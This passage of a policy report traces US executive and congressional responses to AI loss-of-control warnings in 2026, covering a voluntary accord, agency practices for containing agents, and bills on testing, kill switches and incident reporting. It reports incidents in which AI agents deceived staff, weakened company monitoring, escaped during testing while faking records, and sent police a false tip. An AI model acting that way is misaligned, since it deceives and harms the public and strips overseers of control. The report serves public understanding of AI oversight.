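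Companies run or hire everyone involved in the accord's controls, including the outside auditors and the independent committee, which is drawn from a company's own board. The government has no role in these controls, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." Amodei described it as only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The text leaves room for later legislation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

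On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center had become its Super Intelligence Security Center.

A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology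 and economic policy.

An intelligence chief now oversees policy for a civilian industry, which is close to what critics of the security framing feared. But the Super Intelligence Force has not brought the emergency powers that Gladstone wanted. Its stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World," according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

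Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. This is the closest any of these measures comes to promising an intelligence assessment of loss of control, but the announcement does not commit him to cover the subject. The Pentagon's AGI committee must report at almost the same time, and Michael's position gives him a seat on both bodies. Congress could therefore receive two reports that partly reflect the same official's views.

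In October the FTC used legal powers that the security agencies had not used. Lau and colleagues report that it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their recent security incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Because the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, it could demand internal records without showing that AI threatened the nation or that anyone had lost control of it.

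### Ten practices for training and testing agents

On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA's center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or test advanced AI agents. According to Lau and colleagues, the agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to prevent agents from reaching monitoring systems.

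The advice about monitoring makes sense only if an agent might interfere with the monitoring, so the guidance is the clearest acceptance of the warning in any of these measures. Two years earlier, Biden's memorandum had asked the NSA to test whether models could help human hackers. The NSA was now advising companies on how to contain agents that might do the hacking themselves.

Four days later, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring systems. The agents were doing internal coding work, so a company could argue that guidance on training and testing did not apply to them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The practices could make such incidents less likely, but only at companies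 that choose to follow them.

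## What Congress did with the proposals

From September 2023 on, members of Congress proposed licenses, mandatory tests, kill switches and new grounds for suing the makers of the most capable AI models. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The Pentagon's AGI committee, which Congress created through the annual defense bill, was the closest thing to a response in federal law.

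The proposals are still useful evidence because a bill has to define the danger it addresses. In 2023 and 2024, senators proposed the remedies witnesses had recommended but left out loss of control. Loss of control appeared in a Senate bill in 2025, and in July 2026 a House bill proposed requiring companies to report any case within 72 hours.

### Licenses and weapons, 2023 and 2024

About six weeks after Bengio and Russell testified, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test their models before release and report incidents. Victims could sue AI companies, and Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, would not shield those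 companies. The framework also called for export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia.

Altman, Bengio and Russell had all asked for licensing, but the framework did not mention loss of control. A licensing body might have added it later, much as Amodei hoped tests for biological weapons would lead to tests for escape, but Congress never created one.

In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed a narrower framework, in which licenses would depend only on a model's safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. That December, with Hassan as a fifth sponsor, they introduced a bill based on it, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would give a new Commerce Department office up to 90 days to review a model's safeguards before release, with a presumption of approval. The sponsors compared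 this to the way a federal committee screens foreign purchases of American companies.

The bill does not cover loss of control. The sponsors' press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, says the bill deals "exclusively" with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill's findings cite the September 2023 hearing that Hassan chaired. Alstott warned at that hearing about "progressively more general intelligence" as well as weapons, but the bill addresses only the weapons.

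The bill might have covered loss of control in two limited ways. The office would have studied "unforeseen challenges and risks," and an agent that hacked into computers by itself might have counted as a cyber threat. But the bill applied only to models that people in the United States could use, so it probably would not have covered a model that escaped during internal testing.

Even for weapons, the bill required less than Alstott had proposed. He wanted owners of more than 10,000 advanced chips to report them, while the bill's threshold for data centers was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, but it expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Romney, who was retiring, had called it a starting point for discussion.

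### The evaluation bill of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, referred explicitly to loss of control. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would test the most advanced models, and a developer could not release one without taking part in the testing. Companies that broke the rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

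The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario broadly, to include a system that acts against its instructions, changes its own safety rules without permission, pursues goals its designers did not intend or undermines attempts to shut it down. The break-in at Hugging Face would easily qualify, but so might a chatbot that ignores an instruction about the length of its answers. Stix and colleagues warned that this kind of overreach would make officials stop listening.

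The bill would also require the Energy Department to propose permanent rules to Congress, with nationalization listed among the options. In October 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its stock offering that some proposed legislation could nationalize the most advanced AI systems or force companies to shut them down.

The bill got no floor vote in its first year. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

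### Three bills in three days

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was due to introduce the Secure AI Development Act. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, reported that it would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment and set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is dated 22 July. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Lieu said the government needed "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

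The disclosure drew attention to all three bills, but it can't have prompted all of them. Warner's plan was ready that morning, and the FRONTIER Act is too long to have been written overnight. Many of the act's definitions closely follow SB 53, a 2025 California law.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which Gladstone's example would have banned training. The bill uses this threshold only to determine who must follow its rules. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model could cause the harm by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

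The bill also treats loss of control as a "critical safety incident," which a developer would have to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. California's law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. The federal bill omits that condition but does not define loss of control. A cautious company might report an agent that rewrote its own permissions, while another might adopt Gladstone's definition and report nothing until an AI had escaped all human control.

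A companion provision, which may matter more, would also require companies to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. There is an exception for tests designed to provoke such behavior. It probably would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July, because the hacking test they were taking was not designed to make them fake their records.

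The 72-hour rule would have changed little in July, since OpenAI publicly disclosed the escape two or three days after finding evidence of it. The rule would have mattered more for the German website, which OpenAI officials reportedly knew about for weeks. But reports under the rule would be confidential. Congress and the president would get an annual summary without company names, starting by January 2028.

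The heaviest duties would fall on companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. They would have to hire an outside organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The assessors could see unredacted records and talk to staff, and would also assess models that a company uses only internally. This is close to what Hobbhahn later asked the Senate to require, and it would cover the stage of development at which the July escape happened.

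The assessors would apply a weak standard, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Russell had told the Senate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Federal agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which would make the lives of 8 billion people worth $80 quadrillion. Anyone who took both totals literally could accept a 17 percent chance of killing everyone. A sensible regulator would not accept that risk, but the standard sets no upper limit on it.

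The Commerce Department could raise the computation threshold but not lower it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, then by mid-2028 a company could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained at today's threshold, and the new model would fall outside the rules. The House had not passed the bill by early December.

### What the Senate blocked in September

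After Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, several senators tried to act before the midterm elections. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. The bill dealt only with loss of control, and would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States because AI that improves itself might escape human control. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the companies, not the government, would decide when to use the switch.

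Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the kill switch requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build one into "drug prescription analysis." He told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay.

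A threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act would answer much of Paul's objection, since hardly any medical software comes near 10²⁶ operations. A bigger problem with Kennedy's bill is that it depends on a company knowing when to press the button, which OpenAI did not know in July.

Warner made the second attempt on 29 September, the day Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act also needed unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate before the election.

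Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported on 10 September that their bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Letting Warner's bill pass would have weakened Cruz's negotiating position, which may be why he objected.

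The draft Senate AI bill would give AI companies a duty of care to the public, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws with federal rules, according to a Reuters account relayed on 14 September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft looks like a bargain in which companies get one set of national rules and the government gets a veto over their models. Before that report, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

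The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that the committee would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Kennedy attributed the failure to his own party, which he said had "no appetite" for safety legislation. Trump's opposition to regulation also contributed, since few Republicans wanted to defy him weeks before an election. Opposition from the largest companies does not explain the failure well, because OpenAI had written to congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass safety legislation, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

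California did pass laws that month, creating a system of independent organizations to assess new frontier models, an idea the FRONTIER Act shares. Unlike a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, the new laws do not require a kill switch. A federal override would put state laws like these at risk.

### Anthropic's draft

In October Anthropic sent a few congressional offices its own confidential draft, which Politico obtained. Lau and colleagues report that under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to ask a federal court, and could do so only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster. The draft sets the threshold at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the disaster would have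 to result from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

Anthropic's draft lists almost the same harms and numbers as Obernolte's FRONTIER Act but uses them differently. In the FRONTIER Act they describe the danger that companies must manage, and a loss of control must be reported even if nobody is hurt. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to prove them before a court will stop a model. The July attack, which caused no known injuries, would almost certainly not have met that standard.

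It is hard to show that a loss of control is "imminent." A judge can weigh evidence that a terrorist group is using a model to make a pathogen, but if a model hides its behavior, as Kokotajlo warned, there may be no evidence until after it has escaped. A company that the administration has already punished over a contract has good reasons to want a court to review the government's actions, but that review would slow the government in a real emergency.

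The draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded that the company would revise the override and reconsider the thresholds. A month later Amodei publicly asked for a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself, which would go much further than the draft.

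### How the main requests fared

| Request | Sponsor | Date | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Blumenthal and Hawley (framework) | September 2023 | Congress created no agency |
| Limits on computation or a pause | Gladstone AI (report) | February 2024 | Congress set no limit |
| | Sanders (ban on superintelligence and a pause) | September 2026 | No vote |
| Mandatory testing or outside assessment | Romney and four colleagues | December 2024 | Died in January 2025 |
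| | Hawley and Blumenthal | September 2025 | Not passed |
| | Warner (Secure AI Development Act) | July 2026 | Not passed |
| | Obernolte (FRONTIER Act) | July 2026 | Not passed |
| Kill switch | Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | July 2026 | Not passed |
| | Kennedy | September 2026 | Paul blocked it |
| Liability for developers | Blumenthal and Hawley (framework) | September 2023 | Not passed |
| | Hawley and Murphy (planned bill) | September 2026 | Not passed |
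| Crash program to build AGI | The Commission (recommendation) | November 2024 | Congress created no program |

The last row shows that the advocates of a race did not get everything they wanted either. They did better in one respect, because they could win if Congress did nothing to slow the companies down.

### What the China language did

The Romney bill is the clearest case of language about China and other adversaries displacing provisions on loss of control. Its sponsors promised to keep the American industry "dominant over our foreign adversaries" while protecting the country from extreme risks. They worried about foreign governments and terrorists misusing a model, but a model could escape its American developer without any foreign involvement. The sponsors may simply have thought weapons were the more credible danger in 2024.

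Other proposals covered both loss of control and the threat from China. The 2023 framework included both licensing and export controls, and the 2025 bill listed loss of control and foreign weaponization as separate incidents. Neither became law, so it's hard to argue that citing China helped. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed loss-of-control provisions of any of the proposals, and its definitions and reporting rules don't mention China. They mention national security mainly as a reason for companies to withhold or delay information.

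The race argument had more influence over whether Congress acted at all. Speaker Johnson used it against an emergency session in September, when the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign, according to eNCA. But Paul stopped Kennedy's bill with an argument about doctors and search engines, which he would probably have made even if China had no AI industry. On this evidence, language about China mostly accompanied the control provisions in the texts, though it replaced them in the Romney bill and helped keep other bills off the House floor.

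But the table can't show whether Congress accepted the warning. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (September 2026), Bullis counted dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Members can introduce bills easily, and several of these overlap. Only a few percent of bills in any Congress become law. If 30 AI safety bills each had a 3 percent chance, and their fates were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that none passed. So the lack of a law and the long list of bills are equally weak evidence of whether Congress accepted the warning.

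The blocked bills are even weaker evidence of what most senators wanted, because a single objection was enough to stop each one. A recorded vote on a bill like the FRONTIER Act, or a comparison with similar bills that did not mention loss of control, would be stronger evidence.

### The November election

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Because the question combined the two subjects, it counted voters angry about a local data center's electricity use together with voters who feared human extinction. The poll shows that candidates could not ignore AI, but not that voters wanted Congress to prevent a loss of control.

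The result makes it easier to pass legislation, but it will still be difficult. Bills in the table that are still pending will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republicans even if they all agree. In September they were divided. eNCA reported that Sanders wanted a pause, while others in the party preferred tougher reviews or mandatory reporting. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

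The Democrats' new committee chairs will not need Republican votes to investigate AI companies, which many have promised to do. They will be able to issue subpoenas, which they could use to obtain the records of earlier incidents that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation and to make Altman testify.

Democrats have not decided which of the many committees with a claim to AI would write a law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee, a temporary panel formed for one subject. But in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. The House has had a select committee on China since 2023, which became a main forum for the race argument. The China committee can investigate and recommend but not send bills to the floor, and an AI committee would probably face the same limit unless the House gave it more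 power.

Similar ideas have a poor record. In 2023 Lieu and two colleagues proposed a national commission on AI, which Congress did not create. In 2024 Lieu and Obernolte led a House task force whose recommendations did not produce a safety law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues for a joint panel of both chambers because of the danger from automated AI research. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee while running against Chuck Schumer for Senate Democratic leader. Schumer won on 1 December and has not said whether he supports the committee.
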